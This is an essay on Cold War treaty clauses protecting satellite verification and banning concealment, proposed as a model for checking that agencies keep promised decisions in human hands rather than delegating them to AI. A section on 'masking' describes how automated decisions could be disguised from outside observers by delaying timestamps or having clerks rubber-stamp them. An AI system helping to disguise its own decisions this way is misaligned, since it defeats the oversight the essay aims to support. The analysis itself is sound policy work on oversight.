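# Treaty protections for satellite verification as a model for monitoring automation

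## Satellite verification and the problem of monitoring delegated decisions

National technical means of verification (NTM) are the satellites, radars and signal receivers a state uses to check, from outside another state's territory, whether the other state is keeping an arms treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union gave them a formal role in 1972 in the two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's observation or deliberately hide from it. Later treaties included versions of these promises.

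A similar bargain might help outsiders learn whether an organization has quietly let AI make decisions it promised to keep in human hands. The organization may not want to let outsiders in to look.

### Observation without inspectors

"National technical means" was a euphemism for spy satellites, according to Krepon's *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (2010). The term also covered ground stations and aircraft, but satellites did most of the monitoring, according to *Arms control and satellites*, a history in The Space Review based on declassified files. Both countries had flown reconnaissance satellites for over a decade without discussing them in public, and the vague term let them keep that silence while assuring Congress that the treaty could be checked. In 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite just for verification, but the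 Nixon administration turned him down and relied on the euphemism.

*The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a paper by a Rand Corporation analyst, reports that the United States asked for some form of on-site inspection in every arms discussion with Moscow from 1946 to 1970. The Soviet Union usually answered that inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage, and in 1970 it refused to consider the idea any further. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, had suggested in October 1967 that the United States rely on "our own unilateral capability" instead. From July 1968 the government was privately willing to do so, though it kept asking for inspectors.

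The Soviet Union objected to inspections partly because of secrecy and partly because it had less to gain from them than the United States did. Perry quotes John Newhouse, who wrote a history of the talks, as saying that the Soviet Union was a closed society competing with an open one, and that its inspectors would have learned little in America that they could not learn otherwise, whereas American inspectors would have learned a great deal in the Soviet Union.

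Satellites were an acceptable substitute because the things the two sides wanted to limit were large. Corona, the first successful American photographic satellite, began returning film in August 1960. Its pictures were coarse, but a complex of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) is large and takes a long time to build. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, reasoning that Corona would have photographed any that existed. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said in 1972 that confidence in such estimates had allowed Nixon to sign.

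Officers of the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that ran the satellites, were less sure. They complained during the talks that other departments were promising too much on their behalf, and one wrote of the need "to moderate the patent optimism regarding verification".

### What each rival gained from being watched

Secrecy between enemies had been expensive before satellites let them watch each other. Slides by Igor Moric of Princeton University trace how it fed the early arms race. Neither side could check what the other had, so the only safe assumption was the worst one. In the mid-1950s the Soviet air force flew the same aircraft past twice at an air show, and Washington began to worry about a "bomber gap". Fears of a "missile gap" followed, and military spending rose with each scare. Pictures from the Corona satellites later showed serious deficiencies in the Soviet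 nuclear force, which left American war planners less room for hypothetical threats.

So a state can gain by letting its rival see that it is building less than the rival fears. But it then loses the chance to bluff, which the air show suggests Moscow valued.

The clearer Soviet gain was protection for its satellites. In 1960 Soviet spokesmen called using satellites for intelligence unlawful. A decade later the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites, and The Space Review reports that American notes from the talks of late 1970 record a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". The Americans also worried about their satellites, since the Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons that October. With satellite verification, Moscow could also get limits on American missiles without admitting foreigners to its bases. Moric adds a caution that matters for any attempt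 to copy the arrangement: satellites made checking possible once the two governments had political reasons to want a deal, but they did not cause arms control.

Perry sets out the American reasoning as three assumptions. The first was that American sensors could supply conclusive evidence of a violation. The second was that the Soviet Union could not hide a buildup well enough, or for long enough, to threaten the strategic balance. The third was that Soviet leaders would not seriously try to cheat as long as they believed the first two. The third assumption holds while the first two do, but Perry thought that even modest doubt about either of them could make the whole argument fail.

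### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring is the collection of information about what another party is doing. Verification is the larger process of judging, partly from that information, whether the party is keeping its commitments. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report by Patton and Podvig for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses a definition that lists activities, tools, procedures and analysis, "and fundamentally, judgments about what is happening" with the activities an agreement covers. Monitoring doesn't require an agreement. States watch each other constantly, and private groups now watch them too, using commercial satellite images.

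Patton and Podvig illustrate the difference with pledges that the United States and Russia each made in 1991 and 1992 to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no provision for checking. They are certain that the United States did so, because American military planning and procurement are open enough for any independent observer to tell. They think Russia probably did too, but they are much less confident because outsiders know less about its navy.

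Even when everyone accepts the facts, they can disagree about whether a violation occurred. When Senator Henry Jackson called certain changes to Soviet missiles a "clear violation" of a 1974 understanding, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger replied that the United States could allege only a "violation of our interpretation of our unilateral statement". He doubted that the statement bound the Soviets to anything.

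Some observations also fit two explanations equally well. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on testing missiles that release several separately aimed warheads. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office pointed out that American spy satellites also released multiple capsules, which carried their film back to Earth. He reviewed what an observer could measure, including the time and place of release, weight, drag and propulsion, and found nothing that would reliably distinguish a film capsule from a warhead. SALT I did not cover multiple warheads.

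### A promise that a human will decide

A delegation agreement would limit which decisions an organization may hand to AI. No such agreement exists, but a benefits agency, for example, could promise that a human will make every decision to refuse a claim. Software could still gather the documents, check the arithmetic and pay the claims that obviously qualify. A refused claimant would receive a dated letter, but nothing in it would show her whether an official had read her file.

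Much depends on what "decide" means. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, counts a decision as automated if an automated process produces it with "no substantial human involvement". The ministry does not define "substantial", but the involvement of an official who approves a screenful of refusals without reading them would presumably not qualify, even if her name is on every letter. The ministry also places people at a different point in the process from the imagined agency. *Modernising our processes*, from Work and Income, explains that under changes announced for July 2026, software may make more of the rule-based decisions, while a person will handle every review a client requests.

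The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has made a promise closer to the imagined one. In its *Personal information charter*, the department says it "does not use AI to replace human judgement to determine or deny a payment", but acknowledges on the same page that some decisions involve automated processing. In *Department for Work and Pensions*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Western (2026) likewise states that some decisions are automated, but that AI does not automate those about access to services. A delegation agreement would have to settle whether this distinction between AI and other automation is the right one, since a program that applies fixed rules can refuse a claim with no human involved, just as a language model can.

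Outsiders have already tried to check the British promise. Public Law Project (2024), a legal charity, wrote to the department on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, alleging that the department was suspending payments of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, before any official had meaningfully reviewed the case. The department had refused most requests for documents or had released them heavily redacted. The lawyers therefore drew inferences from evidence visible from outside the department, much as an analyst does with satellite photographs. They cited letters to claimants, ministers' replies to members of Parliament, and "the sheer number" of suspensions, which they thought too high for caseworkers to have considered each one. These are allegations in a letter sent before a possible lawsuit, and the department said that a human agent was always involved in the final decision.

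One reason for such a limit comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces that contribution, institutions lose a reason to serve people and people lose the means of correcting them, even without a sudden takeover.

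*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes that scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. A more modest argument is enough for the benefits agency, since a claimant has an ordinary interest in an official who can notice that the rule has produced the wrong result in her case. But human involvement does not fix a bad system. Jamie Thunder of the campaign group Z2K told Big Issue that he welcomed a rollback of AI at the British department, but that suspensions can be devastating whether a human or a machine issues them.

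Kulveit and colleagues argue that rules requiring human oversight give up some of the value that AI offers, and that the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They expect companies to face strong pressure to delegate authority "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". If they are right, a promise to comply will be worth little without some way to check it.

### Automation signatures and masking

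An automation signature is an outwardly observable pattern suggesting that software, not people, made the decisions. For example, refusals might arrive minutes after the application, however thick the file, or an agency might issue more refusals in a week than its staff could have read. Decisions spread evenly across nights, weekends and public holidays would also be suspicious because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, human administrators have working hours and AI systems can run continuously.

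None of these patterns is conclusive on its own. A mail system may send letters at 3 a.m. that officials approved the previous afternoon, and a person can issue a refusal for one missing form very quickly. Allen had the same problem with his film capsules. An observer would be monitoring the agency when she collected the dates and totals, but verifying only when she judged whether officials could have produced them.

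Masking means altering or hiding an automation signature so that observers misjudge who or what decides. The agency's software could reach a refusal in a second, hold it for nine days and release it during working hours. The agency could also hire clerks to press "approve" on everything, so that each record carried a human name while the software still made the decisions. Either method would probably be much easier than hiding a missile complex from Corona satellites.

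Existing law addresses part of this problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that involve no meaningful human participation. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 to a fine of 825 million euros against Uber. Because the regulation is legislation, it binds organizations whether or not they consent.

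The closest current proposal concerns AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose which decisions they treat as "non-delegable", and how often the humans responsible for those decisions reject flawed proposals that testers have planted among the AI's suggestions. The second disclosure is meant to catch rubber-stamping. Companies currently disclose such information voluntarily, and each chooses its own measures. Anthropic, for example, has chosen to report that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. The paper calls for a government transparency standard, which would not by itself limit what a company may delegate, but any delegation agreement would need a list of non-delegable decisions.

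Applying the treaty model to delegation is thus a proposal under test, with no working example. It raises the questions of whether an agreement can forbid masking, as the 1972 treaties forbade deliberate concealment, and whether it can guarantee outsiders access to the data in which the signatures appear.

Access to evidence was hardly an issue in 1972. Satellites could pass over Soviet missile fields without Soviet permission, so the parties had only to promise not to interfere with them. Satellites cannot observe how a benefits office makes decisions. Each claimant has only their own letter, while the agency's computers hold the totals and timestamps. A ban on disguising those records would be hard to enforce if no outsider ever received them.

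## The right to observe and the ban on interfering with it

Article XII of the ABM Treaty (1972) has three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 commits each party to use its own national technical means to check compliance, paragraph 2 forbids interference with those means, and paragraph 3 bans deliberate concealment from them. American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators kept reusing the first two paragraphs, each one sentence long, with small changes until 2010.

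### The wording of Article XII

Paragraph 1 begins with a purpose, "providing assurance of compliance with the provisions of this Treaty". Read strictly, it covers a satellite that counts missile-defense radars but not one that maps airfields for a future attack, though the same satellite can do both. In a paper for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the American government on space, Gleason and Riesbeck (2020) cite a Soviet legal scholar who made a similar distinction in 1979. He argued that observation from orbit became unlawful once it went beyond checking treaties to gathering intelligence. Moscow had proposed a United Nations declaration against all spying by satellite in 1962, and Gleason and Riesbeck doubt that Moscow ever accepted it except for verification.

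Under the treaty, each party "shall use" its technical means, which makes using them a duty. This duty implies a right to observe, since a government can hardly object when its rival does what their treaty requires.

The words "at its disposal" leave the choice of instruments to each party. Neither side had to build better satellites, list the ones it had or share its pictures. A new kind of sensor could come under the clause without an amendment. No treaty or negotiating record defines national technical means. Gleason and Riesbeck explain that both governments wanted to protect their sources and methods. The governments also wanted to deter cheating, because a government that does not know what its rival can see has to assume it might see a great deal.

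This vagueness also widened the protection. American missile-warning satellites detect the heat of Russian test launches, and GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so both might count as means of verification. Gleason and Riesbeck conclude that the two countries in effect extended the ban to all of each other's military and intelligence satellites.

Under paragraph 1, a party may observe only "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Paragraph 2 protects only means that operate in accordance with paragraph 1, so an unlawful method gets no protection. A state controls the air above its territory, and the Soviet Union, which had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, did not give up any right to shoot down another. But it could not shoot down a satellite crossing the same territory in orbit. A party could also lawfully watch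 and listen from ground stations in neighboring countries and from ships in international waters.

### What counts as interference

The treaty does not define "interfere" either. Shooting down a satellite must qualify, but there are gentler ways to stop one from working. *Conflict on the Final Frontier* (2020), a law review article, sorts them by method:

- Jamming drowns out a radio signal. Jamming the signal from a satellite to the ground is fairly easy. Jamming the signal going up is harder, because the attacker must know the satellite's direction and receiving frequency.
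- Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one, which the receiver then processes as if it were genuine.
- Dazzling uses a laser or a similar beam to impair a satellite's sensors temporarily. Blinding damages them permanently.
- Hacking could let an intruder take over an unencrypted command link or alter data at a ground station.

The paper excludes sudden destruction from its definition of interference because it covers only what a victim may do while interference continues. Article XII has no such exception.

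Article XIII also directed the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's private forum for compliance questions, to consider "unintended interference." A powerful transmitter might disrupt a satellite's reception, for example, and an operator who lost a signal for ten minutes might not know whether the disruption was deliberate. A government could raise the matter in the commission without first accusing the other of a violation.

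David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, reads the non-interference clauses much more broadly. In *An Inference about Interference* (2014), he argued that testing an anti-satellite weapon in a way that creates debris already violates them, because the debris will sooner or later get in the way of a verification satellite. The physical danger is real. *The Anti-Satellite Threat* (Babin, Gensler and Hathaway, 2025) reports that a Chinese test in 2007 created more than two million pieces of debris, and that anything larger than a centimeter can damage a satellite. The legal argument is less secure, because a debris cloud endangers every satellite in its path, including the tester's own, and the ABM Treaty provided for discussing unintended interference without calling it a breach. Koplow half concedes the weakness when he says that most readers will find his thesis surprising.

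### No right to enter and no right to data

Article XII lets a party observe from anywhere it may lawfully be, but it does not give inspectors access to sites or require anyone to hand over documents. Under Article XIII, the parties were to provide information "on a voluntary basis", so the Soviet Union could have declined every American question without breaking the treaty. The same was true of the Interim Agreement (1972), which used the same commission. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, write that the agreements from both rounds of SALT provided for short-notice inspections, but the text of the Interim Agreement has no such provision.

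Treaties granted access to sites and data later, through other articles. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that treaties since the 1980s have also required data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and monitored the trucks leaving it. *Sealing Pandora's Box* (Johnson, 2025) explains that New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had separate articles for the shared database, inspections and non-interference.

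This separation mattered when relations broke down. Edward Ifft, a former American arms negotiator, recounts in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) that the two sides agreed to pause inspections during the pandemic in 2020, and that Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and stopped sending the required data in 2023. Up to eighteen inspections a year and roughly 2,000 annual notifications had depended on Russian cooperation, while the satellites continued without it.

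A delegation agreement that copied only paragraph 2 might stop a benefits agency from punishing claimants who compared their refusal letters, but it would not give them the agency's timestamps.

### From the Interim Agreement to New START

In 2010, Krepon traced the clause from treaty to treaty. He cited it as Article XV of the Interim Agreement, but it is Article V. The table follows his list and adds what has happened since.

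| Agreement | Signed | Parties | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Two | United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 |
| Interim Agreement | 1972 | Two | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Two | Renews every five years |
| SALT II | 1979 | Two | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Two | Ended with American withdrawal in 2019 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 1990 | Many | Russia suspended participation, then left in 2023 |
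| START I | 1991 | Two | Expired in December 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | Two | Never entered into force |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Many | Never entered into force |
| New START | 2010 | Two | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is absent because it had no verification provisions and relied on those of START I.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports a count from an Uppsala University research sprint held in April 2026. The database used covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. It contains ten clauses protecting national technical means from interference, all in bilateral treaties. Krepon's list also has ten entries, but two of those are multilateral.

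The treaty texts support Krepon. Article XV of the CFE Treaty forbids a party to interfere with another party's "national or multinational technical means of verification", and Article IV of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty does the same for national technical means. Gleason and Riesbeck also name both treaties. The Uppsala paper does not list its ten clauses, so the reason for the mismatch is uncertain. The database may omit the two treaties or classify their provisions under another heading. Either way, "all bilateral" describes the database but is wrong about arms control in general.

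At least two multilateral treaties already contain such a protection, and states carried out one of them, the CFE Treaty, for years. A multilateral AI treaty with the same protection would therefore be less novel than Andersson Sundén and colleagues say, though the clause has mostly been an arrangement between two rivals.

### Why the clause mostly held

The United States and the Soviet Union each monitored the other by satellite. If the Soviet Union had jammed American satellites, the United States could have jammed Soviet ones, and both would have known less about each other's missiles. The injured party could impose this penalty itself, so it didn't need a court or inspectorate to order one.

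The threat was credible because the clause restricted what a government could do to its rival's satellites but let it develop weapons against them. The Soviet Union resumed anti-satellite tests in 1976, and President Ford ordered the development of an American anti-satellite weapon in January 1977.

Fear of a misunderstanding gave both sides another reason for restraint. Some of the satellites that could be used for verification also warned of nuclear attack. In *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) writes that analysts who see an early-warning satellite blinded may suspect that an attack has begun. A government that only wanted to hide a missile test would therefore risk being mistaken for an attacker. Gleason and Riesbeck add that military lawyers could raise the treaty whenever a commander proposed interfering with a satellite, which slowed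 the decision.

Some evidence suggests that the restraint was imperfect. *Violating SALT*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cites reports that the Soviet Union jammed satellites monitoring missile tests. The jamming allegedly began after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and unnamed intelligence experts called it deliberate because it coincided with test flights. This evidence is thin, and Heritage had an interest in the claim because it was arguing for completing tests of the American anti-satellite weapon. But the public record would probably look much the same if such episodes had been fairly common. In 2020 the United States still had a policy of not publicly attributing interference with its satellites, partly because, as Gleason and Riesbeck explain, an accusation might reveal what its sensors can detect. It is more certain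 that neither side destroyed the other's satellites or openly gave up the bargain.

An agreement between two governments or two rival AI developers could reproduce some of this reciprocity if each depended on evidence about the other. But a benefits agency that stopped its claimants from observing its automated system would lose nothing comparable, because they could not retaliate in kind. A regulator or court would have to impose the penalty.

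### What protected observation found

The best-known discovery came in 1983, when American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States raised the matter with Moscow that July. The treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Large radars take longer to build than the other parts of a nationwide missile defense, so a radar in the wrong place could mean the Soviet Union was preparing such a defense.

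*National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, contains the American case and instructions for American delegates to a 1988 review of the treaty. The radar stood more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory. Soviet officials replied that it tracked objects in space. This answer was clever because the parties had agreed in 1972 to exempt large radars used for space tracking or as national technical means.

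The Americans answered with more evidence that could be seen or inferred from outside. The radar's tilt suited it to watching the horizon, which an early-warning radar must do. It could not follow the launch and landing phases of spacecraft from the existing Soviet test ranges, and it filled a large gap in Soviet missile-warning coverage. The delegates were to demand that the Soviet Union demolish the buildings and blow up the foundations. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

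Satellites found the radar in 1983, but the argument over its purpose lasted six more years. The same instructions told the delegates how to respond if the Soviets proposed sorting radars by their visible features. They were to reply that such comparisons would give "only ambiguous conclusions" about which ones were for missile defense. The United States had a strong case over Krasnoyarsk because the rule concerned location and direction, which a photograph can show. A rule against radars "intended for" missile defense would have been much harder to apply.

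The instructions also give an example of access without a right to it. American officials had visited another disputed site, at Gomel, in December 1987. The United States said afterward that nothing they saw had changed its finding of a violation.

In January 2025 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above New START's limits during 2024. It would not certify full compliance because it could not rule out that Russia had deployed slightly more than the permitted 1,550 warheads. Almost five years had passed since the last inspection, and Russia had sent no treaty data for nearly two years, so the United States was relying mainly on its own technical means.

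Ifft considers satellites effective for watching missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers, but says that the ability to monitor deployed warheads is deteriorating without inspections. One missile can carry several warheads under its nose cone, where satellites cannot count them. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that as confidence declines, intelligence estimates will widen from narrow figures to ranges. He expects commanders to respond by asking for more weapons.

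### What lapsed in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits on warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers, and the legal basis for inspections and data exchanges that Russia had already stopped. The promise not to interfere with satellites also ended. Breaking Defense's *US Missile Warning Sats Fair Game If No New START* (2019) quotes Gleason's warning at a conference that year that, if the treaty lapsed, there would be no prohibition on such interference "for the first time in 50 years".

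The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, also contains the right to observe and the ban on interference, and Johnson lists it among the agreements that outlast New START. But it protects only the means of checking compliance with its own terms, such as seismic stations and satellites watching test sites. A government that jammed a satellite over a missile field could argue that the satellite was not monitoring nuclear tests. Because the treaty is vague about which satellites it covers, the other government could reply that the same satellite also photographs test sites. Either party can end the treaty at the close of a five-year term with six months' notice.

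The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers more satellites, but its language is weaker. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference. According to Gleason and Riesbeck, many scholars think that deliberately interfering with another country's satellite would violate this duty. Gleason and Riesbeck also note that the treaty is less explicit than New START was and does not define a way to settle disputes.

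Customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, may add some protection. Koplow's *ASAT-isfaction* (2009) argued that custom already restrains anti-satellite weapons, drawing partly on the laws of war and international environmental law, but he thought it left gaps and plenty of room for a new treaty. Sixteen years later, Babin and colleagues say it is still unclear whether international law prohibits deploying some or all such weapons. If specialists still disagree about weapons that can make an orbit unusable, custom is a poor substitute for a written ban on dazzling a camera for a few minutes. Koplow's later argument about debris doesn't help, because it depends on treaty clauses that are mostly no longer in force.

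There are several ideas for restoring the promise not to interfere with satellites. Johnson wants the United States to keep it unilaterally, even if Russia interferes with American satellites, and to stop only if Russia gains a significant military advantage. Morić and Korda would include it in an interim agreement without inspections. Gleason and Riesbeck considered a pact on non-interference alone, which might be easier to conclude than a treaty on weapons. But such a pact might also require each side to identify the satellites it wanted to protect, which both sides have avoided doing for half a century.

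None of this had happened by August 2026. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's three central limits for another year, but Ifft describes the offer as covering weapons and not satellites. The day after the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that future arms control had to include China. There were reports at the time that Washington and Moscow had agreed to keep talking, and CFR listed a renewed promise of non-interference among the priorities for American negotiators. But on 5 August *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), cited a source who said that the two countries were holding no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

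## The ban on deliberate concealment

A ban on interfering with satellites does not stop people on the ground from putting a roof over what they are building. Paragraph 3 of Article XII of the ABM Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), addresses this by forbidding "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". It adds that the ban "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Article V of the Interim Agreement has the same wording.

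Negotiators revised the ban on deliberate concealment from one treaty to the next, partly because of disputes in the 1970s over nets, canvas and silo covers.

### What the 1972 wording left open

The ABM Treaty does not define "deliberate". Almost every roof is deliberate in the sense that somebody decided to build it. If the word means that the builder intended to defeat a satellite, then a roof built to keep rain off wet concrete is lawful, even if it also hides a missile silo for months. A builder might also have both purposes, and a photograph of the roof does not show why it was built.

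The second sentence protects existing practices, whatever the motive behind them. A Soviet shipyard that had always assembled submarines under cover could continue to do so, even if its managers welcomed the concealment from American satellites. "Current" presumably means current in May 1972, but the treaty doesn't list the practices it protects. Resolving a dispute over whether a cover was old or new would therefore depend on what each side had photographed before then.

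The ban also applies only to concealment that impedes checking "compliance with the provisions of this Treaty", so a government could hide weapons that the agreements did not restrict, such as mobile ICBMs. The two sides had put off deciding whether to restrict those missiles, and the United States had only declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the Interim Agreement's objectives.

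American negotiators foresaw some of the trouble and issued a statement on 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, stressing that the concealment rule was important for submarines at their berths or in the last stages of construction. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) criticizes them for settling for a unilateral statement instead of seeking clearer wording.

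### American covers over Minuteman silos

The United States had been placing shelters over its Minuteman ICBM silos during construction and modernization since 1962. In 1972 it began using eight shelters of a new design while strengthening silos for the Minuteman III. The crews needed controlled conditions to cure and bond concrete and to do some of the welding.

The Soviet Union complained through diplomatic channels in 1973 and again in the Standing Consultative Commission in January 1975. It argued that the shelters hid the work from its satellites and that the United States should stop using them immediately. The United States replied that the shelters were strictly for environmental purposes. This account comes from a Defense Department paper that Connor returned to President Ford's national security adviser with Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics" (Connor, *SALT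 Compliance*, 1976).

The American explanation is plausible, and the general practice was ten years old when the agreements were signed. But the eight new shelters differed from the earlier ones and came into use in the year of the signing, so Moscow could argue that they were not a "current" practice. They also covered silos during modernization, when a Soviet analyst would presumably have wanted to see the open hole to check that the silo was not being enlarged by more than the agreed 10 to 15 percent.

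Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, called the shelters the "only legitimate and real Soviet concern" among several that Moscow had raised. He said this in a closed hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). His concession is more persuasive because he was defending the American record at the time. The Pentagon still listed the dispute as unresolved in January 1976. Three years later, the negotiators of SALT II wrote a rule that covered it.

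### Soviet camouflage

The United States had seen the Soviet Union conceal work on strategic weapons since the 1960s, and the concealment increased substantially in 1974. At a special session of the commission in early 1975, American delegates gave three examples. The Soviet Union was hiding activity at missile test ranges, apparently related to a new mobile ICBM. It had covered equipment at a missile defense test range, and it was covering hull sections of ballistic missile submarines under construction.

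Soviet delegates answered that none of this violated either agreement and denied any "expanding pattern" of concealment. They said that their submarine yards were working as they always had and that American yards also used covers extensively.

This was a fairly strong legal answer. Even according to the paper Connor forwarded, none of the activities had hindered US checks on any specific provision. The agreements also did not limit mobile ICBMs. The Americans mainly worried about what would happen if the concealment kept spreading.

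In April 1975 American analysts concluded that some of the concealment practices had stopped and that the pattern no longer seemed to be expanding. The United States closed the discussion for the time being. The Heritage Foundation asked whether some concealment was continuing. This was a fair question because the Americans had judged the overall trend rather than each cover, so canvas that stayed in place would have been acceptable.

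Heritage was most concerned about the submarine yards. It described canvas and planking over large parts of a yard at Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, and similar camouflage at Khabarovsk. The Soviet Union could defend these covers as a standard practice that predated SALT I, so Heritage concluded that the exemption for current practices "virtually invites circumvention".

Another dispute began in early 1977, when the United States saw a large net over an ICBM test silo that the Soviet Union was converting. American officials argued that the net could hide a forbidden increase in the silo's size. The Soviet Union replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but later removed the net. Heritage suspected that Moscow did so only because it had already collected the test information it wanted. This is possible, but the same could be said of almost any delayed concession.

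The American complaint about the net resembled the Soviet complaint about the Minuteman shelters. Each government objected to a cover over the other's silo because of what it might hide, and each denied that its own cover broke the rule. Both had something to gain from a rule that applied regardless of the builder's reasons.

### The wording from SALT II to New START

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), repeated the 1972 ban in Article XV and attached several agreed interpretations. The first defined deliberate concealment as measures carried out "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede" verification. Building a roof was therefore not a violation unless its purpose was to defeat observation, and a party alleging a violation had to prove that intent.

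Another interpretation extended the ban to testing, including hiding which launcher an ICBM had come from. This mattered because once a launcher had fired an ICBM in a test, SALT II counted every launcher of that type toward its launcher limit, except those used only for testing and training. A government that hid which launcher it had used might keep the whole type out of the count. A related understanding restricted the encryption of test data. The parties could still test decoys and other deceptive devices meant to get warheads past missile defenses.

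The much blunter rule on silos banned shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification, whatever their purpose. It applied "in addition to" the general ban, so the exemption for current practices probably did not cover silo shelters. An American crew that needed to keep concrete dry would have had to do so in a way that left Soviet satellites a sufficient view. The rule covered only silos, so it did not address the Soviet covers at submarine yards that the Americans had complained about.

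SALT II never entered into force. In 1987, Article XII of the INF Treaty dropped the word "deliberate" and banned concealment measures that impede verification, but it exempted cover and concealment associated with normal training, maintenance and operations within a missile's deployment area, including environmental shelters. The treaty dealt with missiles on mobile launchers, which survive an attack largely by being hard to find, so both armies would probably have rejected a complete ban on hiding them.

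START I (the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) also omitted the word "deliberate" from its ban on concealment. The ban explicitly covered test ranges but exempted concealment practices at ICBM bases and in deployment areas. New START, the 2010 treaty on *Measures for the Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, kept these terms but narrowed the exemption slightly.

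| Treaty | Test for unlawful concealment | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement (1972) | Deliberate, and impedes verification | Current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices |
| SALT II (1979) | Meant to hinder verification; for shelters over ICBM silos, effect alone | The same practices, though probably not for silo shelters; tests of devices for penetrating missile defenses |
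| INF Treaty (1987) | Impedes verification | Normal training, maintenance and operations in a deployment area, including environmental shelters |
| START I (1991) | Impedes verification, including at test ranges | Practices at ICBM bases and in deployment areas; environmental shelters |
| New START (2010) | Impedes verification, including at test ranges | Practices at ICBM bases; environmental shelters |

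So the test became stricter, but the exemptions became broader in some places. SALT II would have outlawed a weather cover that hid a silo from satellites, but START I allowed one at an ICBM base. The later treaties could allow this because they also provided for inspectors, data exchanges and, under the INF Treaty and START I, opening roofs on request. When Russia stopped admitting inspectors and sending data, New START's exemptions stayed the same, so Russia could still cover what it liked at its ICBM bases.

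None of these bans is in force today. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, when the American withdrawal took effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists. New START's ban was the last to end, in February 2026.

### Judging intent or judging effect

A test of intent protects people who have an ordinary reason to cover things, which matters because nobody can build a submarine or repair a silo entirely in the open. But the observer has to prove a motive from photographs, and the builder can nearly always say that the cover is for protection from the weather. The United States gave this explanation for its Minuteman shelters, and the Soviet Union had no way to disprove it.

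Under a test of effect, the observing country need only show that it can no longer check a limit. It knows this better than anyone, but complaining that a net has defeated its cameras would show its rival which net works. Whether a cover breaks the rule also depends on the observer's equipment, since a cover that defeats one country's sensors may not defeat another's. An effect test also needs exemptions, because it covers roofs built for ordinary reasons as well as those built to conceal.

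Some exemptions are easier to apply than others. A satellite can usually show whether a cover stands at a test range or at a missile base. Deciding whether a shelter is "environmental" is harder, because the word describes a purpose. The later treaties removed the builder's motive from the ban, but this exemption makes it partly relevant again.

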